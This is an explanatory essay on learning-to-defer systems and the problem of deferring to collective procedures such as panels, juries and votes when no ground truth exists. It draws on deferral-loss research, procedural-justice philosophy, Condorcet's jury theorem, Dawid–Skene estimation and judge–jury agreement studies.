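# Learning to defer to a collective procedure when there is no ground truth

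## How do learning-to-defer systems decide when to hand over a decision?

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique that trains one system both to decide cases and to choose which cases to hand to an expert. The expert is usually a person, such as a radiologist who reads the chest X-rays that a model classifies badly, or a moderator who reviews the posts that a filter cannot classify. It can also be a larger, more expensive model. Researchers have used the name since 2017, but the technique developed from classifiers that can decline to answer, which date back to the 1950s.

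Nearly all of this work assumes that each case has a ground truth, meaning a right answer that doesn't depend on what any expert says, such as whether a patient has a disease. The system learns when to defer by comparing how often it and the expert would get that answer wrong. This assumption fits some decisions badly. People often entrust a decision to a collective procedure, which is a rule-governed way for a group to reach one binding decision, such as a vote, a jury or a citizens' panel. For some of the questions that groups settle this way, there is arguably nothing beyond the group's decision that could make it right or wrong. An AI that shares such questions with a collective procedure still needs a rule for when to act and when to convene the group, but the standard rule relies on error rates, which can't be defined without a ground truth.

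### A fixed price for not answering

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate it in modern terms. A wrong answer incurs a loss, a refusal incurs a fixed loss ε, and the rule minimizes the expected loss. For each input, the system finds the label with the lowest expected loss. It gives that label if the expected loss is below ε and refuses if it is above ε. At exactly ε, either choice is equally good.

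When every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss of the best label is one minus its probability, so the rule becomes a confidence threshold. With ε = 0.1, the system answers only if its best label has a probability of at least 90%.

Franc and colleagues point out that ε can be hard to state when errors and refusals are measured in different units, such as missed diagnoses and staff hours. They studied two alternatives. A designer can set a ceiling on the error rate among answered cases and answer as many as possible, or set the share of cases to answer and minimise the errors among them. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as a fixed ε, which is to take the ordinary best classifier and refuse cases whose expected error exceeds a threshold. Any score that ranks cases in the same order as expected error can therefore replace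 it, even on a different scale, but a score that ranks them differently will make the system refuse the wrong cases.

### Scoring whoever takes over

Chow's rule uses the same penalty ε for refusing any input, and it doesn't depend on who decides the refused cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that this is a mistake when a person has to decide them. Its example is a melanoma-detection model that does poorly on a rare, non-pigmented form of the disease. A confidence threshold sends those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse than the model at spotting that form, the model should answer despite its low confidence, and the doctor's time is better spent on cases where the doctor is strong.

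Madras and colleagues replaced the constant penalty for passing with the decision-maker's own loss on each case. They also showed that the older scheme is a special case of theirs. If the decision-maker has the same loss on every case, as someone who is never wrong would, the two objectives coincide once the designer adjusts the penalty. Their decision-maker may also have information that the model lacks, such as extra test results, and may be biased against some group of patients, which is a reason to defer to them less often on that group.

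The version that later papers usually start from comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Write x for the case, y for its ground truth and m for the expert's answer. The system has two parts. A classifier h gives an answer h(x), and a rejector r says who decides: r(x) = 0 means that the AI acts, r(x) = 1 that it defers. The loss of the whole system is

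L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The loss is 1 if the AI acts and the classifier is wrong, or if the AI defers and the expert is wrong. If asking the expert carries its own penalty c(x), the expert's error term becomes 1{m ≠ y} + c(x).

The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. If the AI acts, its best option is the most probable label, and the expected loss is one minus that label's probability. If it defers, the expected loss is the expert error, the probability that the expert's answer differs from the ground truth. The system should take the smaller of the two, so it defers when

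max over k of P(Y = k | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The system defers when the classifier's largest class probability is no higher than the probability that the expert is right. If there is a query cost, it is subtracted from the expert's probability, so the system defers less often.

The rule uses only the probability that the expert's answer matches y, not the content of that answer. Mozannar and Sontag remark that their loss depends only on whether the expert errs, and they use this to simplify training.

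### A retinal scan

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) applies per-case estimates of human and machine error to the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. It reports better performance from dividing the scans between humans and the machine than from automating all or none of them.

Suppose that for one scan the classifier gives its best label a probability of 85%, and that the expert is right on 90% of scans like this one. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and querying the expert adds no loss, acting has an expected loss of 0.15 and deferring has 0.10, so the system defers. If each query adds a loss of 0.1, the expected loss of deferring rises to 0.20, so the system acts. Over a thousand such scans, deferring would prevent about 50 errors, but the queries would add as much loss as 100 errors. The two options break even when a query adds a loss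 of 0.05, the difference between the classifier's and the expert's error rates.

On a second, blurred scan, the classifier has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 55% chance. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 for rejecting a case, Chow's rule rejects this scan because the classifier's chance of error, 0.40, exceeds the penalty. The deferral rule keeps the scan even if there is no penalty for consulting the expert, because it hands over a case only when the expert is more likely to be right.

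Real systems keep this form but add detail. *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026), a system for glaucoma screening, gives missed disease and false alarms different costs because missing a disease is usually worse. It also assigns each human grader an operating cost, accounts for which graders are available for each image, and limits the share of images it may pass on. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) suggest a general formula for the cost of deferring to a given expert: a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed fee.

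### What the system has to learn from

The system has to estimate the two probabilities in the rule from examples. In the standard set-up of Mozannar and Sontag, each example consists of a case, its true label, and the expert's answer.

There are two common ways to use the triples. One is to train a classifier on the true labels, train a second model to predict whether the expert will match the true label, and defer whenever the second model's confidence is higher. The other, used by Mozannar and Sontag, is to train a single model with an extra "defer" output, which training raises only on examples where the expert's answer equals the true label. They prove that the minimiser of their training loss, over all possible functions, agrees with the optimal rule. The single model also makes better use of scarce data. In a test on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert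 who knew five kinds perfectly and guessed on the rest, it reached 70.12% system accuracy with 2,000 training images, against 62.33% for the two-model method.

Either way, the true label comes in twice. It scores the classifier, and then it scores the expert.

Missing expert answers are less of a problem. Mozannar and Sontag also ran an experiment in which only a small part of their images had human annotations. They trained a model on that part to predict when a typical annotator errs and used it to fill in the missing annotations. Their system reached 96.29% accuracy, compared with 95.09% for the two-model method. However, every image, annotated or not, had its true label.

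Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that organisations seldom have data like this in practice. In their running example, an online shop uses a model to check most purchases for fraud, and analysts review a small fraction, perhaps 5%. The analysts see only the purchases on which the model is least confident, so a model of the analysts' behaviour fitted to those cases may well fail on the rest.

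Their other, more fundamental objection is that learning to defer needs labels that are independent of the humans whose work it scores. Often these do not exist, because the decision determines what anyone can observe afterwards. Nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent, or whether a defendant who was refused bail would have been rearrested. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Leitão and colleagues discuss partial remedies, including filling in a missing label where several experts agree, and learning from the money gained or lost instead of from labels.

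This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't refute the theory. The declined purchase was either fraudulent or honest, even if the shop never learns which. The expert's error therefore has a definite value in this case, though it is hard to estimate.

### The fallible expert in current work

Research from 2026 models the expert more realistically but still measures error against a label. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) starts from a loss with separate terms for the expert's error against the label and the cost of calling the expert. The resulting rule is to defer when the expected reduction in loss is at least the cost of the call. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses nearly the same condition for numerical predictions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists among its limitations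 that its analysis assumes labeled examples with observed expert outputs.

The assumption of a true label is most explicit in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), which defines y as the true label and m as the prediction of "a fallible expert". As evidence that human accuracy changes over a working day, the paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Its system therefore lets the probability that the expert is right vary with time, while the relation between cases and true labels stays fixed. On simulated experts whose accuracy drifts, the system beats the ordinary method in all three test domains.

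One of those domains is hate speech moderation, for which Mozannar and Sontag used the tweets from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). Three or more crowd workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither, and the majority decision became the label. Tweets without a majority got no label. About 5% of the tweets counted as hate speech by majority vote, and only 1.3% by unanimous vote. So when Mozannar and Sontag simulate an expert who is right 90% of the time on these tweets, "right" means matching the majority vote of a few crowd workers.

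Davidson and colleagues had reasons to treat the workers' vote as a reasonably accurate measurement with some errors. They gave the workers a written definition of hate speech, and they suggest in their error analysis that some tweets were mislabeled because workers skimmed them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, that whether a post is hateful or merely offensive "is not an objective fact". It examines a different set of labelled posts, HateXplain, in which 42.6% of all disagreement between annotators is over that distinction. If the paper is right, careful reading would not remove all of this disagreement, because some of it comes from people drawing the line in different places.

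### A forum and its panel

Unlike crowd workers, the voters in this next example have authority over others. An AI moderates an online forum whose rules also provide for a panel of 11 randomly drawn members, who can decide by majority vote whether a post stays up. The panel's verdict, V, binds everyone, including the AI. For each new post, the AI can keep it, remove it, or convene the panel. An AI decision that contradicts the panel has a cost of 1. Convening the panel has a cost, c, of 0.2 because it takes up the time of 11 people. This cost plays the same role as the query cost in the clinic.

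Most of the deferral loss carries over easily to the forum. The case x is the post, h(x) is the AI's decision to keep or remove it, and the expert's answer m is the panel's verdict. The correct answer y is harder to supply. A clinic that doubts its expert's reading of a scan can order a better test, or wait to see whether the patient's sight gets worse. The forum has no better test. It could ask its founder, some crowd workers, or a second panel of 11. But if its rules give none of them the power to declare the first panel mistaken, and its members recognise no standard for what belongs on the forum apart from what a properly drawn panel decides, then the founder's and crowd workers' answers are further opinions about the post, and agreement with them doesn't measure the panel's accuracy.

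Without y, the classifier's error 1{h(x) ≠ y} and the panel's error 1{m ≠ y} are both undefined, so neither half of the loss has a value. The optimal rule also depends on the probability that the panel is right, which was only hard to estimate in the fraud example but is undefined in this forum. The obvious fix is to use the panel's verdict in place of the true label, but this changes what both halves of the loss mean. It also brings back a version of the shop's problem, because the panel never votes on the posts that the AI decides alone.

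## When is a procedure's verdict the standard itself, and when is it only evidence?

Whether the panel's verdict can stand in for the true label depends on what makes a group's decision right. On one view, the outcome of a fair vote is right because the vote was fair. On another, voters are looking for an answer that exists before they vote, and they may get it wrong. The expert-error term in the deferral loss, 1{m ≠ y}, is defined only if the panel can be wrong in this second sense.

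### Cakes, trials and bets

The usual starting point is a classification in *A Theory of Justice*, by the political philosopher John Rawls (1999). He begins with a cake that several people want to share equally. If the person who cuts it takes the last piece, he will cut equal slices, because otherwise the others would leave him the smallest. People have a standard of fairness before they choose a procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

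Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The court should convict a defendant if and only if he committed the offence. Like the equal slice, this standard is independent of the procedure, but no set of legal rules guarantees that a court will meet it. Rawls stresses that a court can conduct a trial properly and still convict an innocent person through an unlucky combination of circumstances, with nobody at fault.

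Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. Suppose people voluntarily make a series of bets with an expected gain of zero, and nobody cheats. Whatever distribution of cash results is fair, because no independent standard fixes how much each player ought to hold. According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, a trial procedure is just because of the outcomes it produces, whereas a lottery winner holds the prize justly because the organisers ran the lottery fairly.

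In learning-to-defer terms, the cake-cutter is an expert with zero error, and the criminal court is an expert with error above zero. The gamblers' error is undefined, because there is no ground truth y to compare their result with.

Rawls says the outcome of a pure procedure is right only "provided that the procedure has been properly followed". A player who loads the dice doesn't win fairly. Likewise, if one member of the forum fills four of the panel's 11 seats with duplicate accounts, the resulting majority has no claim to decide what belongs on the forum. So even when no outside standard can contradict a verdict, people can still challenge its procedural validity, which is whether the procedure was properly followed.

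A procedure's verdict can be the standard itself only if people have actually carried out the procedure. Rawls observes that almost any distribution of cash could have come from fair gambles, so a distribution isn't fair just because it could have. This is a difficulty for an AI that only predicts how a panel would vote, because the panel hasn't voted.

Following the rules on the day may not be enough either. Oba's *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality* separates three parts of a pure procedure in Rawls's theory: the rules for individual transactions, fair background conditions such as access to education, and periodic adjustments that keep those conditions from eroding. Rawls illustrates the adjustments with the draft in professional sports, where the teams that did worst last season get the first pick of new players. The forum's background conditions could erode too, for example if a run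 of lenient verdicts drove one group of members off the site. Later panels would still be drawn at random and vote honestly, but the earlier verdicts would have partly shaped the pool of members they were drawn from. If Oba is right about Rawls, the later verdicts would lose some of their claim to be fair, although no panel broke a rule.

### A scorer whose word is final

Rawls's classes concern what makes an outcome right. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was interested instead in whether anyone may overturn it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he uses a game to explain what is wrong with the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

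At first the players keep score themselves, applying a scoring rule as honestly as they can, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, so their own opinions about the score no longer affect the result. The scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. He may make an honest mistake, or be drunk, and record a run when the batsman never moved. The run still counts, but the ruling is wrong because it misapplies the scoring rule.

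Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. A player who announces the score in this game can only be predicting the scorer's choice. One could call the scorer infallible, but Hart says it would be more accurate to call the question of infallibility meaningless, since the scorer has nothing to get right or wrong.

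Nobody could tell from the scoreboard alone which of the two games was being played. They differ in whether the players and the scorer accept a rule with a core of settled meaning, which makes some rulings plainly wrong. Outside that core, the rule doesn't determine the answer and the scorer has to choose. Hart also allows that one game can turn into the other. A few bad rulings don't change the game, but if they become frequent and the players keep accepting them, they are no longer playing cricket. A forum could change in the same way. Its panels might start out applying a written rule against harassment, and years later the members might accept any decision a panel makes, whatever the rule says.

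Hart accepted that judges have some discretion, but he thought they still answer to shared standards, as Adams (2021) also notes in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, defends this view using an example from Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol must use judgement, but he can choose the wrong five. If his orders are to pick any five he likes, his choice may be foolish or unfair, but it can't be contrary to orders. Shiner argues that Hart's judges are like the sergeant who must find the most experienced men.

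The same test applies to the forum's panel, and the result depends on the panel's instructions. If the panel must remove posts that publish a member's home address, keeping such a post is a mistake, even if nobody can reverse the decision. If the panel must decide whether a post belongs on the forum, with no further standard, the case is much closer to scorer's discretion.

Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that "we are infallible only because we are final". The case concerned four Black prisoners sentenced to death in North Carolina who had asked federal courts to re-examine their convictions. Jackson thought that such reviews had got out of hand. He pointed out that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some of the decisions because judges see things differently, and that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the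 Supreme Court's reversals. He concluded that a reversal doesn't prove that justice is better done. Similarly, if a second forum panel reversed the first, that wouldn't prove the first one wrong.

Jackson's opinion as a whole doesn't make the Supreme Court a case of scorer's discretion, though his remark would if read literally. He says that a judgment usually stays binding even if new facts come to light, which presupposes that a judgment can miss facts.

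The prisoners' complaint was largely about procedural validity, which doesn't depend on whether they were guilty. Each of them claimed that racism had tainted the selection of jurors, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*. Justice Hugo Black wrote in his dissent that one county's refilled jury box held the names of 145 Black people and 1,981 white people, although Black people made up 45% of the population. The majority ruled that refilling the box had cured the earlier discrimination.

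Griffioen (2015), in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, doubts that officials' rulings can be separated so neatly from the facts they rule on. In June 2010 the baseball pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when the umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe. Fans who saw the video were outraged, and Joyce apologised. Griffioen argues that the call itself is part of what makes a runner safe. Once Joyce had made it, the runner was allowed to stay on the base, and the game continued on that basis. The call did have these effects, but Hart's scorer has the same power over the result of his game. If there was nothing for an umpire to get wrong, it is hard to see what Joyce was apologising for, or why the league later expanded video replay.

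### Why not toss a coin?

Votes are harder to classify than bets or baseball. One theory, fair proceduralism, treats a democratic decision as legitimate simply because it came from a fair procedure. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the philosopher David Estlund objects that nothing could be fairer than a coin toss, so if only fairness mattered, a community might as well toss coins instead of holding elections. In the forum, the panel costs 0.2 per post and a coin costs practically nothing, so by the same reasoning a coin should replace the panel. Few people would accept deciding by coin toss. Estlund infers that they want more than fairness from a vote, and suggests that they expect voters' opinions to be at least somewhat intelligent, and so to do better than chance.

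Adding discussion doesn't save a theory based only on fairness. Estlund describes a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip", in which people debate and then choose at random among the options that still have any support. If ten panelists want to keep a post and one wants to remove it, each outcome gets a 50% chance. Someone who cares only about fairness has no reason to prefer a majority vote to this procedure. Anyone who replies that debate helps the better arguments win is relying on more than fairness, because the arguments must be better by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote.

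Estlund calls a standard procedure-independent if it is independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision, though it may still refer to a hypothetical one. So if the forum's members think the right decision is the one a fully informed panel would reach after unlimited discussion, they have a ground truth, and the real panel, which may have spent ten minutes on the post, has an error rate.

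Defenders of fair proceduralism have a good reason to prefer a vote to a coin flip. A vote tends to select what most people think best, while a coin flip ignores everyone's opinion, and this is a reason to vote even if the majority is no wiser than the minority. A vote also gives each person an equal share in the decision, whereas a coin flip makes their influence equal only by giving them none. Estlund himself says that a theory based on this equal role has an undeniable advantage, other things equal, because it doesn't have to claim that the decisions are of high quality.

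The reply explains why people vote, but it doesn't quite make a small panel's verdict the standard of correctness. Suppose 60% of all members would vote to remove a certain post. About 25% of randomly drawn panels of 11 would still have a majority for keeping it. If the vote is meant to do what most members think best, those panels get it wrong. For a panel's verdict to be incapable of error, members would have to make the stronger commitment that these 11 people's decision settles the matter, whatever the rest would have said. A forum could adopt such a rule, but it doesn't follow from the value of voting.

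It is also unclear how many theorists the coin-flip objection applies to. Estlund admits that perhaps nobody has defended fair proceduralism in its bare form. He has accused the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading proceduralist, of "political nihilism", but Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, argues that the charge rests on a misunderstanding. Falling back on fairness doesn't avoid controversy, though. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron emphasises how deeply people disagree about justice. Estlund replies that if reasonable disagreement is enough to rule out a basis for political authority, it rules out fair proceduralism too.

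Under Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, a procedure gets its authority partly from its tendency to find the truth, but its verdicts can bind people even when they are wrong. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) uses the jury as its model. If a properly run trial acquits someone, other people have a moral duty not to punish him privately, and if it convicts him, the jailer has a duty not to let him out. Within limits, these duties hold even when the jury is wrong. They would not hold if the court decided cases at random.

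Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better than others what should be done should therefore rule. He thinks that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and reasonable people may doubt that the supposed expert is one. In his view, a democratic procedure therefore needs to beat chance and be the most accurate of the procedures that people can generally accept, but it needn't be the most accurate one available.

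This directly challenges the standard deferral rule, which gives each case to whoever is more likely to be right. The rule makes sense for a retinal scan, because the patient wants the right diagnosis and has no stake in who gives it. If Estlund is right, it doesn't make sense for a jury trial, even if the AI is more accurate than the jury.

A forum's procedure needs less justification than a state's. Estlund relies on the accuracy of democratic procedures to justify their authority partly because most people have never consented to their government. People who join a forum arguably do consent to its rules, much as gamblers agree to their bets, so they could choose to give binding power to a panel that is no better than chance at anything.

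### Three readings of a verdict

These arguments leave three ways to read a verdict V, and each of them treats expert error differently.

A verdict may be only evidence of an independent truth. The crowd workers' votes on hateful tweets are like this if, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, a careful reader can find the right category. The expert-error term then keeps the form Mozannar and Sontag gave it, with V in place of the expert's answer m. If the AI is less likely to be wrong than the group, it should decide the case itself. It may also overrule the group when it has better evidence, as a doctor may overrule a vote among colleagues when the biopsy results come back. As in the fraud example, the group's error rate exists even if it is hard to estimate.

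A verdict may instead be binding although fallible, like the rulings of Hart's scorer and Estlund's jury. There is still a ground truth, so expert error is still defined, but the AI has no right to act on that error. Suppose that on some type of case a jury would be wrong 10% of the time and an AI 5% of the time. Under the standard rule, with no query cost, the AI should decide every such case. If the jury's verdict is binding, its 10% error rate is a reason for legislators to improve trials, perhaps by letting juries see the AI's analysis, but it doesn't entitle the AI to convict anyone. Prosecutors do drop many charges without a trial, but they can do so because the law gives them that power, not because they are more accurate than juries.

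Finally, a verdict may be constitutive, meaning that it makes the answer right, as in fair gambling and scorer's discretion. The designer should then drop the expert-error term. Setting it to zero would give the same arithmetic, but would suggest that someone had checked the panel's decisions and found them all correct, when there was nothing to check them against. The procedure itself can still go wrong, and an invalid procedure may carry its own penalty.

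A jury's finding of fact is the clearest example of a binding but fallible verdict. Jackson mentions disputes over whether the police coerced a confession. Whether they did is a question of fact, but he thought federal courts should rarely reopen it once a jury and the state courts had settled it.

A zoning vote is a harder case. Suppose a town votes on whether to allow shops on a residential street. Some residents want somewhere to buy bread and others want quiet, and there may be no fact about which matters more. If so, the vote makes the decision right, but only within limits. Rawls describes the outcome of a pure procedure as just so long as it is "within a certain range", and a vote to keep an ethnic minority from living on the street would be outside it. Estlund would probably treat the whole vote as binding but fallible, since he thinks some political decisions are better than others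 whatever the voters say. His view is convincing for questions of justice such as tax rates, his own example. It is less convincing for a choice between bread and quiet, where it's hard to say what the losing side could mean by calling the result incorrect rather than unwelcome.

The forum panel's verdict is constitutive when its only task is to decide what belongs on the forum, since the members recognise no other standard for that. But many posts raise several questions at once. Suppose a post accuses a member of selling fake concert tickets and quotes what it says are his private messages, and the panel votes 7 to 4 to remove it. Some of the seven may have thought the messages were forged. Others may have thought they were genuine but that quoting them broke a written privacy rule, and the rest may simply not want public accusations on the forum. If the messages later turn out to be genuine,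 the verdict still stands, but the panelists who voted to remove the post because they thought the messages were forged were wrong about that.

The philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Griffioen discusses, distinguished a judge's finding in a property dispute, "It is yours", from the order "You shall have it", though one sentence can do both. The forum could also separate the two, by asking first whether the messages are genuine and then whether the post should stay. An AI that can examine the message files may well be right about the forgery more often than 11 volunteers, and on that question the forum can compare error rates as the clinic does. It could give the AI's finding to the panel before the vote. But if the messages are genuine and break no written rule, and the only question left is whether the forum wants accusations like this one, there are no error rates to compare, however much the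 AI knows about the tickets.

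## Can a collective's error rate be estimated without true labels?

A forum panel judging whether quoted messages are genuine can be wrong, so the expert-error term in the deferral loss has a definite value. The forum may never learn that value, because the accused member denies writing the messages, the accuser insists they are genuine, and nobody can recover the originals. The forum has only a record of how people voted on many such posts. Several methods estimate an error rate from this kind of record, but they all assume something about how the voters' mistakes are related, and the forum can't confirm that assumption from the votes alone.

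### Eleven voters who are right 60% of the time

The oldest result on the subject is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In its modern form, if independent voters answer a question with one correct answer, and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) start from this form in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*.

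Suppose each of the forum's 11 panelists can tell a genuine message from a forged one 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 11. The majority is right when k is at least 6. Adding the terms from 6 to 11 gives about 0.75, so the panel's error is 25%, compared with 40% for a single member. A panel of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse: if each member were right only 40% of the time, the panel of 11 would be right only 25% of the time, and larger panels would do worse.

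This calculation requires knowing beforehand that each member is right 60% of the time, and it depends heavily on the members judging independently. Suppose that on half of the posts, all 11 panelists hear and believe a rumour before the vote, and the rumour is right 60% of the time. On the other half they judge independently as before. Each member is still right 60% of the time, but the panel is right only about 68% of the time (half of 60% plus half of 75%). Adding members can't raise this above 80%, because everyone still follows the rumour on half of the posts.

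The rumour reduces the accuracy of unanimous votes even more. If the members judge independently, a unanimous panel of 11 is right almost 99% of the time, by Sasahara and colleagues' formula. With the rumour, nearly all unanimous votes come from posts where everyone believed it, so a unanimous panel is right only about 60% of the time. The tally is 11 to 0 in either case, so the forum cannot tell from it which situation it is in.

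### Inferring the errors and the answers together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without true answers, using the pattern of agreement across many cases. They applied the method to patient records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently.

It assigns each rater a table of probabilities: how often the rater gives each answer when the truth is "forged", and how often when it is "genuine". It also estimates how common forgeries are. The software documentation in Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes two alternating steps. With a starting guess, they run as follows:

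1. Guess the true label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each rater departs from them. This gives the error tables.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for each case. For "forged", multiply the overall share of forgeries by each rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if the messages were forged. Do the same for "genuine", and rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.
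4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This can improve on a majority vote. If one rater is careful and four guess at random, the careful rater's answers get more weight.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities in step 3 is valid only if their answers are independent given the truth. Once we know that a message is genuine, learning that Ann called it forged shouldn't make it more likely that Bob did too. This assumption fails when raters share a bias.

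Suppose five raters, A to E, label 100 posts as genuine or forged. D and E are always right. A, B and C are right about most posts, but they label every post from a new account as forged, including 20 that are genuine.

| Posts | A, B and C answer | D and E answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | forged | forged | forged |
| 40 | genuine | genuine | genuine |
| 20 | forged | genuine | genuine |

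The majority vote labels the 20 disputed posts as forged, so the estimated error rate for A, B and C in step 2 is zero. D and E appear to have called 20 of 60 forgeries genuine, an error rate of one third on forgeries. In step 3, the score of a disputed post for "forged" is 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 0.07. Its score for "genuine" is zero, because A, B and C are estimated never to call a genuine post forged. The labels don't change, so the method stops. The final estimated error rates are 0% for A, B and C and 20% for D and E, but the true rates are 20% for A, B and C and 0% for D and E.

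A better starting guess wouldn't solve this. If the method starts from the true labels, it stays there, but the recorded votes are much less probable under that solution than under the wrong one. If mistakes are independent, three people are less likely to make the same 20 mistakes than two people are. The maximum-likelihood solution therefore attributes the mistakes to the two who were right.

A deferral system trained on these labels would count an AI that judged all 100 posts correctly as wrong on 20 of them, and the panel as wrong on none. It would learn to send only those 20 posts to the panel, each time replacing a right answer with a wrong one and incurring a penalty of 0.2.

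### Judges as a second opinion on juries

The best-known attempt to measure a real collective's accuracy this way concerns criminal juries. It relies on Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study *The American Jury* (1966), which asked American judges how they would have decided the cases their juries were deciding, in more than 3,500 trials from the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with data that the National Center for State Courts had gathered in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Those judges recorded their own verdicts before they heard the jury's. However, a judge's answer on a questionnaire had no consequences for anyone, so it may differ from what the judge would have decided in a trial without a jury.

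Leaving out juries that failed to reach a verdict, the results were:

| | Kalven and Zeisel | NCSC (290 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |

The judge and jury agreed in 80% of the older cases and 77% of the newer ones. Since both convict most defendants, they would have agreed about 62% of the time by chance.

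Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, turned these agreement rates into estimates of accuracy without assuming that the judge is right. In the simplest case, judge and jury are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

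p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1))

The NCSC cases give a jury accuracy of 87%, and the Kalven and Zeisel cases give 89%. The equation has a second solution, because a judge and jury who were each right only 13% of the time would also agree in 77% of cases. Spencer takes the higher solution, and few people would object, but ruling out the lower one requires outside knowledge about courts.

He says 87% and 89% are probably overestimates if judges are at least as accurate as juries on average and if their errors are either independent or tend to coincide. Both conditions are plausible, since judges have more experience and hear the same witnesses as the jury. The estimate is quite sensitive to how much more accurate judges are and how often the two err together. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the NCSC figure falls to 82%. If shared evidence and shared prejudices make the two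 agree 11.5 points more often than they would if their errors were independent, it falls to 78%.

Spencer also fitted a more detailed model, which treats the correct verdict as hidden, much as Dawid and Skene do, and adds the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. Its estimates of jury accuracy range from 83% to 85%. In his preferred version, juries convicted about 25% of the defendants who were truly not guilty and acquitted about 14% of those who were guilty. The judges would have convicted 37% of the not guilty and acquitted 2% of the guilty. These estimates are rough because the trials were not a representative sample, the standard error on the 25% is 7 points, and the model assumes that misleading evidence doesn't cause judge and jury to err together. Spencer calls the results "no basis for action other than future studies".

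A less obvious difficulty is that "accurate" can mean two things. Spencer distinguishes the verdict that a rational observer with perfect information would reach from the verdict that the evidence presented in court legally justifies. If a guilty man goes free because the prosecution lost the key document, the jury is wrong by the first standard and right by the second. Spencer says that his 87% applies to either standard. The arithmetic works for both, but this means that the agreement data don't determine which standard the jury fails to meet 13% of the time.

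Some of the disagreement may have causes other than factual mistakes. According to Eisenberg and colleagues, Kalven and Zeisel attributed it partly to different readings of "reasonable doubt" and to jurors' feelings about the defendant and disagreement with the law, and didn't think that juries had misunderstood the evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues' own data suggest that judges need less proof than juries to convict. Suppose a judge and a jury both think there is a 90% chance that the defendant did it, but only the judge thinks that is enough to convict. The formula counts this as an error by one of them, even though they agree about the facts.

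### Deferral systems trained on consensus

Several recent deferral methods need no true labels for training. The first was LECOMH (2023), which Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) describe in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* as able to train on noisy expert labels alone. Its successor, LECODU, also chooses how many experts to involve.

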